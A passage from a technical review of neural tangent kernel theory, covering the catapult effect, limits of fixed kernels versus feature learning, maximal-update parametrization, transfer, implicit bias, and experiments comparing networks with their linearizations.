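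This happens because two random inputs of high dimension d are nearly orthogonal, so x·z/d is close to zero. The tangent kernel is a smooth function of this quantity, and near zero it is approximately a constant plus a linear term. The linear term is the kernel of ordinary linear regression. The higher-order terms together contribute too little to the kernel matrix to affect training much at first.

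If only the hidden layer is trained, the theorem requires the width and the number of examples to exceed d^(1+a), up to constants, for some small a > 0. For d = 1,000 and a = 0.1, that is about 2,000. The width does not have to grow with the number of examples, so the theorem covers networks that later leave the kernel regime. The network and the linear model agree for a number of steps of order (d log d)/h, where h is the step size, which is long enough for the linear model to converge if the data vary by similar amounts in every direction.

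Hu and colleagues checked the result with a network of width 256 on 20,000 synthetic examples with 50 inputs each. For about the first 1,000 steps, its training and test losses were indistinguishable from those of the linear model. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network kept improving. In classifying shrunken CIFAR-10 images as cats or horses, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, also matched a linear model for about the first 1,000 steps.

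These runs used plain gradient descent on the squared loss. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) reviews the finding that, with ordinary training settings, the tangent kernel changes fastest in the first few epochs, so a fixed kernel may describe later training better than early training.

### Step sizes above the threshold

A linear model diverges when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, but a network can still converge because its kernel can shrink during training. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) call this the catapult effect in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*.

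Their simplest model is f = (u·v)/√m, with two weight vectors of length m, trained on the input x = 1 with target 0 and loss f²/2. The tangent kernel is a single number, Θ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, which is about 2 for random starting weights. One step of gradient descent with step size h changes the output and the kernel as follows:

f ← (1 − hΘ + h²f²/m) f

Θ ← Θ + (hf²/m)(hΘ − 4)

These equations are exact. If m goes to infinity at a fixed number of steps, the terms with f²/m vanish and only the linear model remains, which converges when h is below 2/Θ₀ and diverges above that. At finite width, if h is above 2/Θ₀, the output grows until f²/m is no longer negligible. If h is also below 4/Θ₀, the kernel then shrinks, and once hΘ falls below 2 the output can converge to the target.

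The table shows values computed from the equations for m = 1,000, Θ₀ = 2, an initial output of 1 and h = 1.5, which lies between the thresholds of 1 and 2.

| Step | Output (target 0) | Kernel Θ | hΘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 1.52 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The loss rises from 0.5 to about 185 before it falls, and the kernel ends at about 0.12. In a much wider network, the output has to grow larger, to about √m, before the kernel changes much. Since the output roughly doubles at each step, a network a thousand times as wide needs only about five more steps. The kernel changes by a substantial factor at any width if the number of steps grows like log m. The constant-kernel theorems still hold because they fix the training time before the width grows or assume a step size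 below the threshold. The transition at 2/Θ₀ becomes sharper as the width increases, according to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023).

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on deep networks with the squared loss, where Θ₀ is now the largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a large residual network on CIFAR-10, the kernel's largest eigenvalue settled below 2/h when h was between 2/Θ₀ and 4/Θ₀. The initial rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. ReLU networks kept training up to a step size of about 12/Θ₀, three times the limit in the simple model, and the theory does not explain why.

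For a fixed number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from step sizes above 2/Θ₀. That comparison favours large steps, because small ones make less progress. When Lewkowycz and colleagues instead gave each run the same total training time (number of steps times step size), the residual network still did best above 2/Θ₀. A convolutional network was about equally accurate at all step sizes up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate with the size of the final kernel.

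After the catapult, training can become nearly linear again. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearized a network at its tenth step, and the linear model matched the network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/Θ₀. A model linearized at the start could not match it above 2/Θ₀. The minimum-norm result may then still apply to the rest of the run, but with the changed kernel and the new starting parameters that the first steps produced.

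*Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found a catapult phase in deep linear networks trained with the logistic and exponential losses, under conditions on how separable the data are. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) examined the parametrization common in practice, which has no 1/√m prefactor. Under this parametrization, the largest stable step size in the catapult model shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so the catapult effect alone cannot explain why wide networks remain stable at larger step sizes.

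## What a fixed kernel cannot learn, and wide limits that do learn features

The theorems on minimum norm and maximum margin rely on a kernel that is fixed before training. If the target depends on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input, such a kernel can need far more examples than a network that learns features. Networks in some infinite-width limits still learn features, so width alone does not cause this limitation. The theory of implicit bias is much less complete for those limits.

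### One hidden direction

Let the inputs be spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, so that each coordinate behaves almost like a standard Gaussian. The target is

f\*(x) = g(u·x), with g(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z)

where u is a unit vector that the learner does not know. Statisticians call this a single-index target, and a function of a few directions a multi-index target. For large d, the two brackets are nearly pure harmonics of degree 2 and degree 3.

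A kernel method trained on n examples predicts with a combination of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), which do not depend on the targets. There are about d³/6 independent harmonics of degree 3, so these n functions can reproduce at most a fraction n/(d³/6) of the cubic part's squared length, averaged over all directions u. If the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that its value stays the same when both inputs rotate together, the same limit holds for every u. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, ten thousand examples can therefore capture only a few per cent of the cubic part.

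A network can use the quadratic part of the target to find u. In a ReLU network with random input weights w of length 1 and an initial output of zero, the first gradient step moves each w along the average of y σ′(w·x) x over the examples. With enough examples, this average is roughly proportional to (u·w)u, so every w moves parallel to u. Since u·w is typically about 1/√d, the step size must be of order √d to move the weights substantially. After the step, the units depend mainly on u·x, so fitting g with the output weights is a problem in one variable.

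The useful part of the gradient has length about 1/√d, and the random error from using n examples has length about √(d/n), so the useful part dominates once n is well above d². Learning the cubic part then doesn't multiply the number of examples needed by any further powers of d, while the kernel needs about d³ examples for it.

If the target were z³ − 3z alone, the leading term of the gradient would vanish, and this first step would not find u.

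### Lower bounds for kernels

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, prove the general version of the limit on kernel methods for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. For any whole number ℓ and small δ > 0, if n is below d^(ℓ+1−δ), every method that predicts with a rotation-invariant kernel has error at least as large as that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ, up to terms that vanish as d grows. Kernel ridge regression reaches this error once n exceeds d^(ℓ+δ), even with a penalty close to zero. The error falls in steps as n passes d, d² and d³. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, no such method does better than predicting zero everywhere until n is close to d³.

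The tangent kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth if the starting weights are Gaussian, so extra layers do not help in the kernel regime. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, whose kernels depend on how the pixels are arranged. It implies a gap between kernels and networks only for targets that a network can learn from fewer examples. There is no such gap for a cubic polynomial with arbitrary coefficients, because it has on the order of d³ coefficients and any method needs on the order of d³ examples to learn them.

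The number of neurons imposes a similar limit, even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues show that if the width lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a network linearized in its hidden weights can fit polynomials only up to degree ℓ + 1. In their simulations with 30 and 50 dimensions, this linearized model did no better than predicting a constant when the target was the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. A nonlinear network did much better, but they had chosen its hidden weights using knowledge of the target, so this shows only that a suitable network exists.

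Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, consider an even simpler target, a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs. A weighted sum of r features chosen independently of the target can reach a squared error of 1/50 only if r times the largest weight magnitude |uᵢ| grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Gradient descent on a single neuron, however, learns such targets efficiently.

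The proof builds a wave out of about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same input weights and different biases. Waves in random directions are almost uncorrelated with any fixed function, so a fixed set of features with moderate weights cannot approximate most of them. If the features could approximate every neuron with moderate weights, they could also approximate the waves, so a fixed set of features cannot approximate every neuron this way.

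However, the theorem requires very high accuracy because the neuron's weight vector has length d³. If the neuron is rescaled so that this vector has length 1, the theorem rules out only squared errors below 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. Ghorbani and colleagues prove a stronger result in this respect. For a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and a typical activation, the linearized model's error does not shrink as d grows, even if the width grows like any fixed power of d.

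A shortage of neurons matters even for quadratic targets. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, study f\*(x) = b₀ + xᵀBx with Gaussian inputs, squaring activations and unlimited data. Let ρ be the number of neurons divided by d, and let τ = Tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²), where Tr(B) is the sum of the diagonal entries of B and ‖B‖² is the sum of all its squared entries. For ρ below 1 and large d, the network linearized in its hidden weights fails to explain a fraction

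(1 − ρ)²(1 − τ) + (1 − ρ)τ

of the target's variance. If B has no negative eigenvalues, they prove that stochastic gradient descent on the full network fits the target along the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, one for each neuron.

For example, suppose the target is the sum of the squares of 10 out of 100 coordinates, so τ is 0.1. The linearized model with 50 neurons misses about 28% of the variance because its random weights span only 50 of the 100 dimensions. A fully trained network needs only 10 neurons to fit the target exactly. Both models reach zero error with 100 or more neurons, so this gap disappears in wide networks. For cubic and higher-degree targets, the gap remains as long as the number of neurons stays proportional to d.

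### Fewer examples with learned features

Showing that a network needs fewer examples than a fixed kernel also requires a proof that the network succeeds. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, give such a proof for a classification problem in which only the first two coordinates matter. These are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) in class +1 and (0, 1) or (0, −1) in class −1, and every other coordinate is a random sign. Four ReLU units can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which has the correct sign for every input.

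With fewer than about d² training examples, where d is the input dimension, every classifier that linearly combines the tangent kernel's values at the training inputs misclassifies a constant fraction of new inputs. This holds at infinite width and for any training loss. The two classes differ in x₁² − x₂², which is one of about d²/2 quadratic harmonics, and the kernel gives it no more weight than the others. If a network with at least four hidden units is instead trained on n examples by minimizing the logistic loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights, its error is at most of order √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

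This guarantee concerns the global minimizer of the penalized loss, which has the largest margin the network can achieve for its weight norm. It does not imply that plain gradient descent finds this minimizer. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds a global minimizer in a polynomial number of steps for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but their proof requires a differentiable activation, so it does not formally cover the ReLU.

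Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, analyze training itself. The target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions of a Gaussian input, with noise in the labels. The algorithm has four stages:

1. It subtracts the best linear fit from the labels.
2. It takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with a weight decay that exactly cancels their starting values.
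3. It draws new random biases.
4. It trains only the output weights, again with weight decay.

If the quadratic part of the target involves all r directions, d²r + drᵖ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how evenly the quadratic part involves those directions. A kernel needs on the order of dᵖ examples. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, these expressions are about two million and a trillion, respectively. The required network width is of order rᵖ and does not depend on d.

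The condition on the quadratic part excludes the pure cubic target. For targets that violate the condition, Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for methods that use the labels only through noisy averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input. A heuristic conversion turns this bound into d^(p/2) examples, or d^1.5 for a cubic, which is still far below the kernel's d³.

The d^(p/2) bound applies to one class of methods, not to training in general. Gradient descent can beat it by using the same examples more than once. After one step on an example, the weights depend on its label, so the next gradient from that example contains a nonlinear function of the label. Such a function can have a quadratic part even when the label has none. For example, y = z³ − 3z has no quadratic part, but y² has a strong positive correlation with z² − 1.

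At the other extreme, an increasing function g has a linear part, so the average of y times x points along u with a length that does not shrink with d. A number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough to find u. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) proves that stochastic gradient descent learns such single-index targets from a number of examples linear in d, up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples a network needs thus depends mostly on how easily it can find u, whereas the number a kernel needs depends on the degree of the whole target.

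### When the inputs already show the direction

These results assume inputs that vary about equally in all directions, except perhaps in a coordinate or two, so the inputs alone do not show which directions matter, whereas real inputs often do. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs that, in a rotated basis the learner does not know, have a larger variance s in d₀ of the d coordinates and variance 1 in the rest. The target depends only on the d₀ high-variance coordinates.

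For a rotation-invariant kernel, the effective dimension of the inputs is then d_eff = max(d₀, d/s), and learning a target of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ samples. The table gives this number for d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and ℓ = 4.

| Variance s of the relevant coordinates | Effective dimension | Examples needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 8 | 128 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 64 | 16 | 65,536 |

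At s = 64, the kernel does as well as it would without the irrelevant coordinates. Its implicit bias toward strong features now favours the right functions.

Simulations with these dimensions agreed with the theory. The error of tangent-kernel regression rose quickly as s fell, and the curves for different values of s nearly coincided once Ghorbani and colleagues plotted them against the effective dimension. A network with 4,096 hidden units had a substantially lower error, which rose more slowly as s fell. The theory does not explain that rise.

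They suggest that image classification resembles the favourable case, because most of the variation in images lies in low spatial frequencies and the labels depend mostly on those frequencies. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, a two-layer network and the corresponding kernels were about equally accurate. Adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images made the inputs vary more evenly in all directions, and the kernels' accuracy dropped quickly while the network's fell less.

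In another test, they replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that the labels depended on the weaker high frequencies. Kernels again lost accuracy faster than the networks, which were fully connected for Fashion-MNIST and convolutional for CIFAR-10. The experiments support the explanation, but the model is simplified, since the relevant structure in images is unlikely to be a fixed set of linear directions. A kernel that matches a network on a standard image dataset is therefore weak evidence that the network did not learn features.

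### Wide limits in which features move

A network can become infinitely wide and still turn its neurons towards the relevant directions. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, contrast lazy training, which fails on functions of one direction, with training in the mean-field limit. This limit uses the network

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

with the step size multiplied by the width m. As calculated earlier for the prefactor 1/m, each weight then moves by an amount that does not shrink with width.

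The order of the units does not matter, so for large m we can describe the network by the distribution of its units' weights. The output is the average of aσ(w·x) over this distribution, which changes during training. Each unit follows its own gradient, which depends on the other units only through the current errors on the training examples. The tangent kernel is an average over units, as in the kernel regime, but it uses their current distribution instead of the initial one. If the units turn towards u, the kernel becomes more sensitive to differences along u.

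In deeper networks, a prefactor of 1/m in every layer shrinks the signal by a factor of √m at each layer after the first, because a sum of m random terms has size √m. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that the values entering the hidden units then tend to zero as m grows, in all layers but the first. According to *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025), networks with more than four layers start at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A suitably enlarged first step can get training started, and all layers then learn features.

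Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, avoid the problem with the maximal-update parametrization (μP). It changes two layers of the standard parametrization, which uses the same step size for every layer. μP divides the output by √m and rescales the input layer so that its weights start at the same size but learn faster. The table gives the resulting sizes after absorbing all prefactors into the weights.

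| Layer | Typical starting weight, standard | Typical starting weight, μP | Relative step size, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | m |
| Hidden | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1 |
| Output | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m |

In μP, the derivative of the output with respect to one hidden unit's value is about 1/m. One gradient step therefore changes a weight between two hidden layers by about 1/m, much less than its initial size of about 1/√m. But each hidden unit sums m such changes, which reinforce each other, so its value changes by order 1 and the features move. Under the tangent-kernel scaling, the same calculation gives a change of order 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens.

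The updates are called maximal because larger ones would make the hidden values or the outputs diverge as the width grows. The standard parametrization has no infinite-width limit in which features move and the output stays finite. With a step size of order 1/√m, for example, the network's output grows to order √m after one step. For a single hidden layer, μP coincides with mean-field scaling.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) restates μP as one rule for all layers. At initialization, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector should be of order √(outputs/inputs). For an output layer with one output and m inputs, this is 1/√m, while the standard parametrization gives about 1. Yang and Hu remove the extra factor of √m by dividing the output by it.

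### Pretraining and transfer

Transfer learning trains a network on one task and then continues on another, usually with fewer examples. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post discussed on the Alignment Forum, argues that kernel models cannot explain why this works. (GP stands for Gaussian process, the kind of random function that an infinitely wide network computes at initialization.) In the kernel limit, the function each neuron computes does not change during training, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist already at initialization.

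In this limit, pretraining leaves the kernel unchanged, so it affects fine-tuning only through the starting function. If the network has learned a function f_A on the first task, fine-tuning with the squared loss ends at the earlier kernel regression solution, with f_A in place of the random initial output.

For example, suppose the tangent features are two coordinates and the model learns a first task exactly, with true weights (1, 1). The second task reverses the sign of the first, so its true weights are (−1, −1), and it has one training example, with features (1, 0) and target −1. The table gives the prediction on a new input with features (0, 1), where the correct answer is −1.

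| Training on the second task | Weights | Prediction (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|
| From zero, fixed kernel | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| From the first task, fixed kernel | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| New output weight on the learned feature x₁ + x₂ | (−1, −1) | −1 |

With a fixed kernel, pretraining makes the prediction worse than starting from zero. If the two tasks had been identical, pretraining would have given the correct answer. In the last row, the model has learned that only the sum of the two coordinates matters, and one example is enough to determine the new output weight.

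The strongest reply in the comments came from johnswentworth, who objected that the theorem concerns individual neurons, while useful features may be combinations of many neurons. Such combinations can change by an amount that does not vanish with width, and the post's author accepted this for some of them. These changes still do not help transfer, however. The vector h(x) of the last hidden layer's values has length of order √m, and training changes it by a vector of length of order 1. A new output layer learns through the inner product h(x)·h(z)/m, which therefore changes by at most order 1/√m. The change in the full tangent kernel also vanishes as m grows.

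Johnswentworth also pointed out that when many solutions fit the data, the starting function can influence which one the model reaches. The example shows that this is correct, and the author replaced the claim that kernel models cannot transfer at all with the claim that they transfer as little as possible. Training on one task that depends on recognizing eyes does not reliably help with another unless eyes have a similar relationship to the output in both.

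The commenters discussed an experiment by Maddox and colleagues that seemed to show transfer with a tangent kernel. The post's author found that the experiment used the kernel of a network already trained on the first task. Its success is evidence that the kernel changed usefully during pretraining, which cannot happen in the fixed-kernel limit.

Transfer can provably help feature-learning networks. In Damian and colleagues' setting, a second target depends on the same r directions as the first but combines them differently. Retraining only the output weights takes about rᵖ new examples, regardless of d. No method can achieve a better rate for arbitrary polynomials of degree p, even if it knows the r directions in advance.

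Yang and Hu also computed the infinite-width μP limit for two tasks that rely on learned representations: learning word vectors and classifying handwritten characters from a few examples of each. In both, the limit outperformed finite networks and the kernel limits. According to the forum post, the limit is so hard to compute that these experiments used networks with very few layers or linear activations.

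### Implicit bias without a fixed kernel

In the kernel regime, the architecture, starting weights and training data are enough to predict the end point of regression before training begins. Comparable results for feature learning exist only in special cases. If training an infinitely wide two-layer classifier converges in a suitable sense, the limit is the classifier with the largest variation-norm margin. For diagonal linear networks, the penalty that training implicitly minimizes has an explicit formula at every initialization scale, but these networks compute only linear functions of the input.

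For deep networks in μP, *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* proves that the learned features stay linearly independent while moving substantially from their initial values. If training converges, it therefore converges to a global minimum of the training loss. This parallels the result that kernel training fits the data, but the theorem does not identify which global minimum training reaches.

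According to a result described in Vardi's survey of implicit bias, no nontrivial penalty that depends only on the parameters can describe the solution that gradient flow selects for a single ReLU neuron with the squared loss. Any general description must therefore use more information, such as the training inputs or the path that training takes.

Whittle and colleagues propose such a description. They work with squared loss, gradient flow and smooth activations, and assume that the tangent features of the training examples stay well away from linear dependence along the training path and near the solutions that fit the data. In the kernel regime, the parameters stay in a flat plane, θ₀ plus the span of the tangent features. When the features change, the plane bends into a curved surface. At the solution, this surface crosses what they call an output fibre, the set of parameters that give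 the same training outputs. Moving along the fibre leaves the training loss unchanged but can change predictions on new inputs.

This explains why even a tiny penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² can shift the solution of a feature-learning network. The penalty pulls the parameters straight back towards θ₀, and on a curved surface part of that pull acts along the fibre. In the earlier example f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with the start (2, 0), that part is about 11% of the pull at the point where gradient flow ends. The training loss does not oppose it, so the parameters drift towards the fitting point closest to the start. In this model every fitting point gives the same function, but in a larger network the drift can change predictions.

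The remedy is to measure distance along the curved surface instead of through the space around it. The gradient of the resulting penalty, geodesic ridge, has no component along the fibre at the solution, so as the penalty's strength goes to zero, the penalized solution approaches the one that gradient flow reaches. When the surface is flat, the penalty reduces to ‖θ − θ₀‖². Whittle and colleagues note that many other quadratic penalties also select the right point in the kernel regime, so they add two requirements, invariance and additivity, to single out geodesic ridge.

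Geodesic ridge does not predict the solution in the way the RKHS norm does, because constructing its curved surface requires information about where training ends. The surface consists of the parameters from which gradient flow would reach the same end point as from θ₀. It also depends on the training inputs, whereas the RKHS norm of the tangent kernel is the same for every dataset. The result identifies a penalty that does not disturb training, but it does not yet establish which functions a feature-learning network is biased toward.

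Computing distances along the surface is not feasible for large networks, so Whittle and colleagues suggest penalizing the squared length of the path taken during training, a method they call arc ridge. This path is at least as long as the distance along the surface, and under exact gradient flow the penalty is equivalent to early stopping. In transfer experiments with images and text, arc ridge gave the expected advantage when the pretrained starting point contained useful information.

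Other work derives guarantees from the kernel at the end of training. Lavie and colleagues describe the rich regime as one in which a kernel that adapts to the target takes over the role of the fixed one. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the gap between training error and error on fresh noisy labels at the same inputs. When the model is nearly linear around its trained parameters, the bound depends on the effective dimension

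D = Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²

where λ is the strength of a penalty on the squared weights and the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of the trained tangent features. Classical kernel theory has the same formula with the features at initialization. If training leaves ten eigenvalues far above λ and the rest far below it, D is close to 10, however many parameters the network has. The gap is then at most of order √(D/n), or about 0.03 for 10,000 examples, before constants.

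The bound applies to any sufficiently regular local minimum of the penalized loss, under a condition on how the minimum changes when one label changes. It does not require the kernel to stay near its initial value, and in experiments on synthetic and benchmark data, training compressed the tangent features. But evaluating D requires training the network first, and the theorem does not explain why gradient descent reaches a minimum where D is small.

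## Experiments comparing networks with their linearized versions

The theorems on implicit bias describe a linearized model or a kernel. Researchers can test whether they apply to a real network by training the network and its linear counterpart on the same data and comparing the two. The counterpart can be the network's linearization, which uses the tangent features at its random starting weights, or the infinite-width kernel. A network and its linearization start from the same weights, so a gap between them must come from nonlinearity or from stopping training too early. A gap between the network and the infinite-width kernel can also come from the randomness of a finite network.

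If a network and its linearized version give the same outputs on new inputs, training has selected the same function for both. Equal accuracy is much weaker evidence, because two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images can still disagree on 40% of them. Unequal accuracy shows that the functions differ, but not why. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods, uses this kind of experiment as an example of how to test an idealized theory. According to the essay, agreement should be close early in training, improve with width, and fade as features change.

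### Tests of matching outputs

In 2019, Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits for 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) steps and measured how far the weights moved relative to their initial norm. At width m, the relative change fell like 1/√m in the first and last layers but like 1/m in the layers between. All the layers move a similar total distance, but a matrix that connects two hidden layers has m² entries, so its initial norm grows like m, compared with √m for the first and last layers.

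During training, the tangent kernel of a network of width m changed by an amount closer to 1/m than to the 1/√m that the proofs guarantee. The random difference between a network's initial kernel and the infinite-width limit shrinks only like 1/√m, so a wide network's kernel stays closer to its initial value than that value is to the limit. Accordingly, Lee and colleagues predicted training more accurately with the network's own initial kernel than with the limiting kernel.

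They also trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 images of horses and planes. Its loss, individual outputs and individual weights closely followed the formula for its linearization. They then trained 100 tanh networks of width 8,192 from different random starts and recorded the outputs along a line between two training images. The mean and spread of these outputs followed the theoretical prediction throughout training. Because these tests include inputs outside the training set, they support the claim that training selects the predicted function. However, the network trained on 256 images had about 23 million parameters, or 90,000 per image, which is a far higher ratio than in practical networks.

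In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels (the convolutional counterpart of units) on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the squared loss and momentum. Its outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close to those of the linearized network trained in the same way. The researchers chose step sizes small enough to approximate gradient flow, which ordinary training usually does not do. The gap between a network and its linearization grew with the number of training examples and shrank with width. With cross-entropy on the full MNIST dataset, the gap became much larger late in training if the two models had already separated before their outputs began to grow steadily.

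*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks with the infinite-width kernel itself, on a regression problem with inputs on a sphere. The networks had widths from 64 to 512, and the step size was a tenth of the largest that is stable for the kernel model. After a short initial phase, the difference between the network's and the kernel model's predictions shrank during training and was smaller for wider networks. The test error of the wider networks also approached that of the kernel model. The proofs require far larger widths than these.

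### An accuracy gap with two causes

Chizat and colleagues tested whether the kernel regime explains the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks. They trained a standard image classifier, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10, subtracting its initial output and multiplying the difference by a factor α between 1 and 10⁷. As α increased, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. More of the ReLU units also stayed active on the same test images as at the start of training, a sign that the network was close to its linearization.

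They then widened VGG-11 eightfold and a ResNet-18 sevenfold, and trained each one both normally and with α = 10⁷.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, trained normally | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, trained normally | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

These differences of 28 and 34 percentage points are weaker evidence against the kernel account than they look, because the linearized models also failed to fit their training data, despite having far more parameters than examples. The minimum-norm and maximum-margin theorems describe models that have fitted the data, so they do not apply to these runs. Linear models on other fixed features can also do much better. Chizat and colleagues cite a random-feature method with 84.2% test accuracy.

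They traced the poor fit to the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. With 500 images and ten outputs per image, the kernel matrix has 5,000 eigenvalues. The largest 0.2%, about ten of them, were roughly ten times as large as the next ones, and the rest fell approximately like 1/i, where i is the rank. By this rule, the largest is about 5,000 times the smallest. Since the largest eigenvalue limits the step size, gradient descent needs thousands of steps to reduce the error in the slowest directions, and the full dataset has many more such directions. Images made of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, which suggests that the cause is the architecture and not the data.

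Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found the same problem in a different convolutional network, which used global average pooling to average each feature over all positions in the image before the output layer. After more than ten million steps, its linearized version was still below 90% training accuracy and had a test accuracy of about 70%. According to earlier work they cite, this kind of pooling increases the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue by a factor equal to the number of pixels, or 1,024 for CIFAR-10. The infinite-width kernel for the same architecture, which needs no gradient descent, reached a test accuracy of 77%. Slow optimization and the randomness of the finite kernel therefore together lowered the linearized network's test accuracy by about seven points.

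Chizat and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without this problem. A network with three ReLU units generated the targets from 100-dimensional inputs, and a network with 50 units learned them from 1,000 examples. Test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linearized model. Early stopping did not remove the disadvantage of larger weights. Here the difference comes from the regime, but the target suits feature learning because it depends on only three directions in the input.

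### Solving the kernel problem exactly

Kernel regression can be solved directly as a system of linear equations, which avoids slow optimization and leaves no step size or number of steps to choose. Calculating the kernel for a convolutional network is difficult, but Arora, Du and colleagues found an efficient exact method in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. With pooling, the method compares every position in one image with every position in another, which is about a million pairs of positions for each pair of CIFAR-10 images.

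They compared these kernels with networks of 1,024 channels, trained with the squared loss and without data augmentation, weight decay or batch normalization. The version without pooling flattens the last layer into one long vector, so each position in the image has its own output weights. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Layers | Network, flattened | Kernel, flattened | Network, pooled | Kernel, pooled |
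|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, a record at the time for a method that used only a kernel fixed in advance. The linearized networks in the earlier experiment reached only 57% and 62%. Their architectures were different, so the gap does not measure exactly how much accuracy they lost to slow optimization, but it shows that their low accuracy is not typical of tangent kernels.

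The pooled networks with four or more layers are still five to seven percentage points more accurate than their kernels. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits that the kernel theory does not explain. The comparison slightly favours the networks, because each network's reported accuracy is the best of three step sizes and the kernel has no corresponding setting. It also does not measure whether a network and its kernel make the same mistakes.

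The result can reverse on small datasets. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared similar kernels with a ResNet-34 on 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 training images. With 320 images, the 14-layer kernel reached 36.6% accuracy and the ResNet 33.2%. With 1,280, the ResNet could be ahead. The ResNet is not the finite version of that kernel, so the experiment compares two classifiers and does not test the linearization.

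### Separating random variation from bias

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* is a much broader comparison. It covers fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 units and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, with and without pooling. Lee and colleagues trained baseline networks with the squared loss, a small constant step size and no weight decay, then changed one condition at a time.

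One change was to average the outputs of 64 networks trained from different random starts, which removes most of the variation due to initialization. The table gives percentage test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 1/√m scaling.

| Architecture | One network | One linearized network | Average of linearized networks | Infinite-width kernel | Average of networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46 | 49 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
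| Convolutional, flattened | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 | 71 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 81 | about 70, still training | – | 77 | 85 |

A single fully connected network reached 46% accuracy, 12 points below its kernel. The linearized network was almost as far behind, and averaging brought both to the kernel's 58%. The gap therefore comes mostly from random initialization, rather than from training having a different and worse bias than the theory predicts. Subtracting the initial output to reduce the effect of initialization, a step also recommended in the regression theory, raised a single network's accuracy to 52%.

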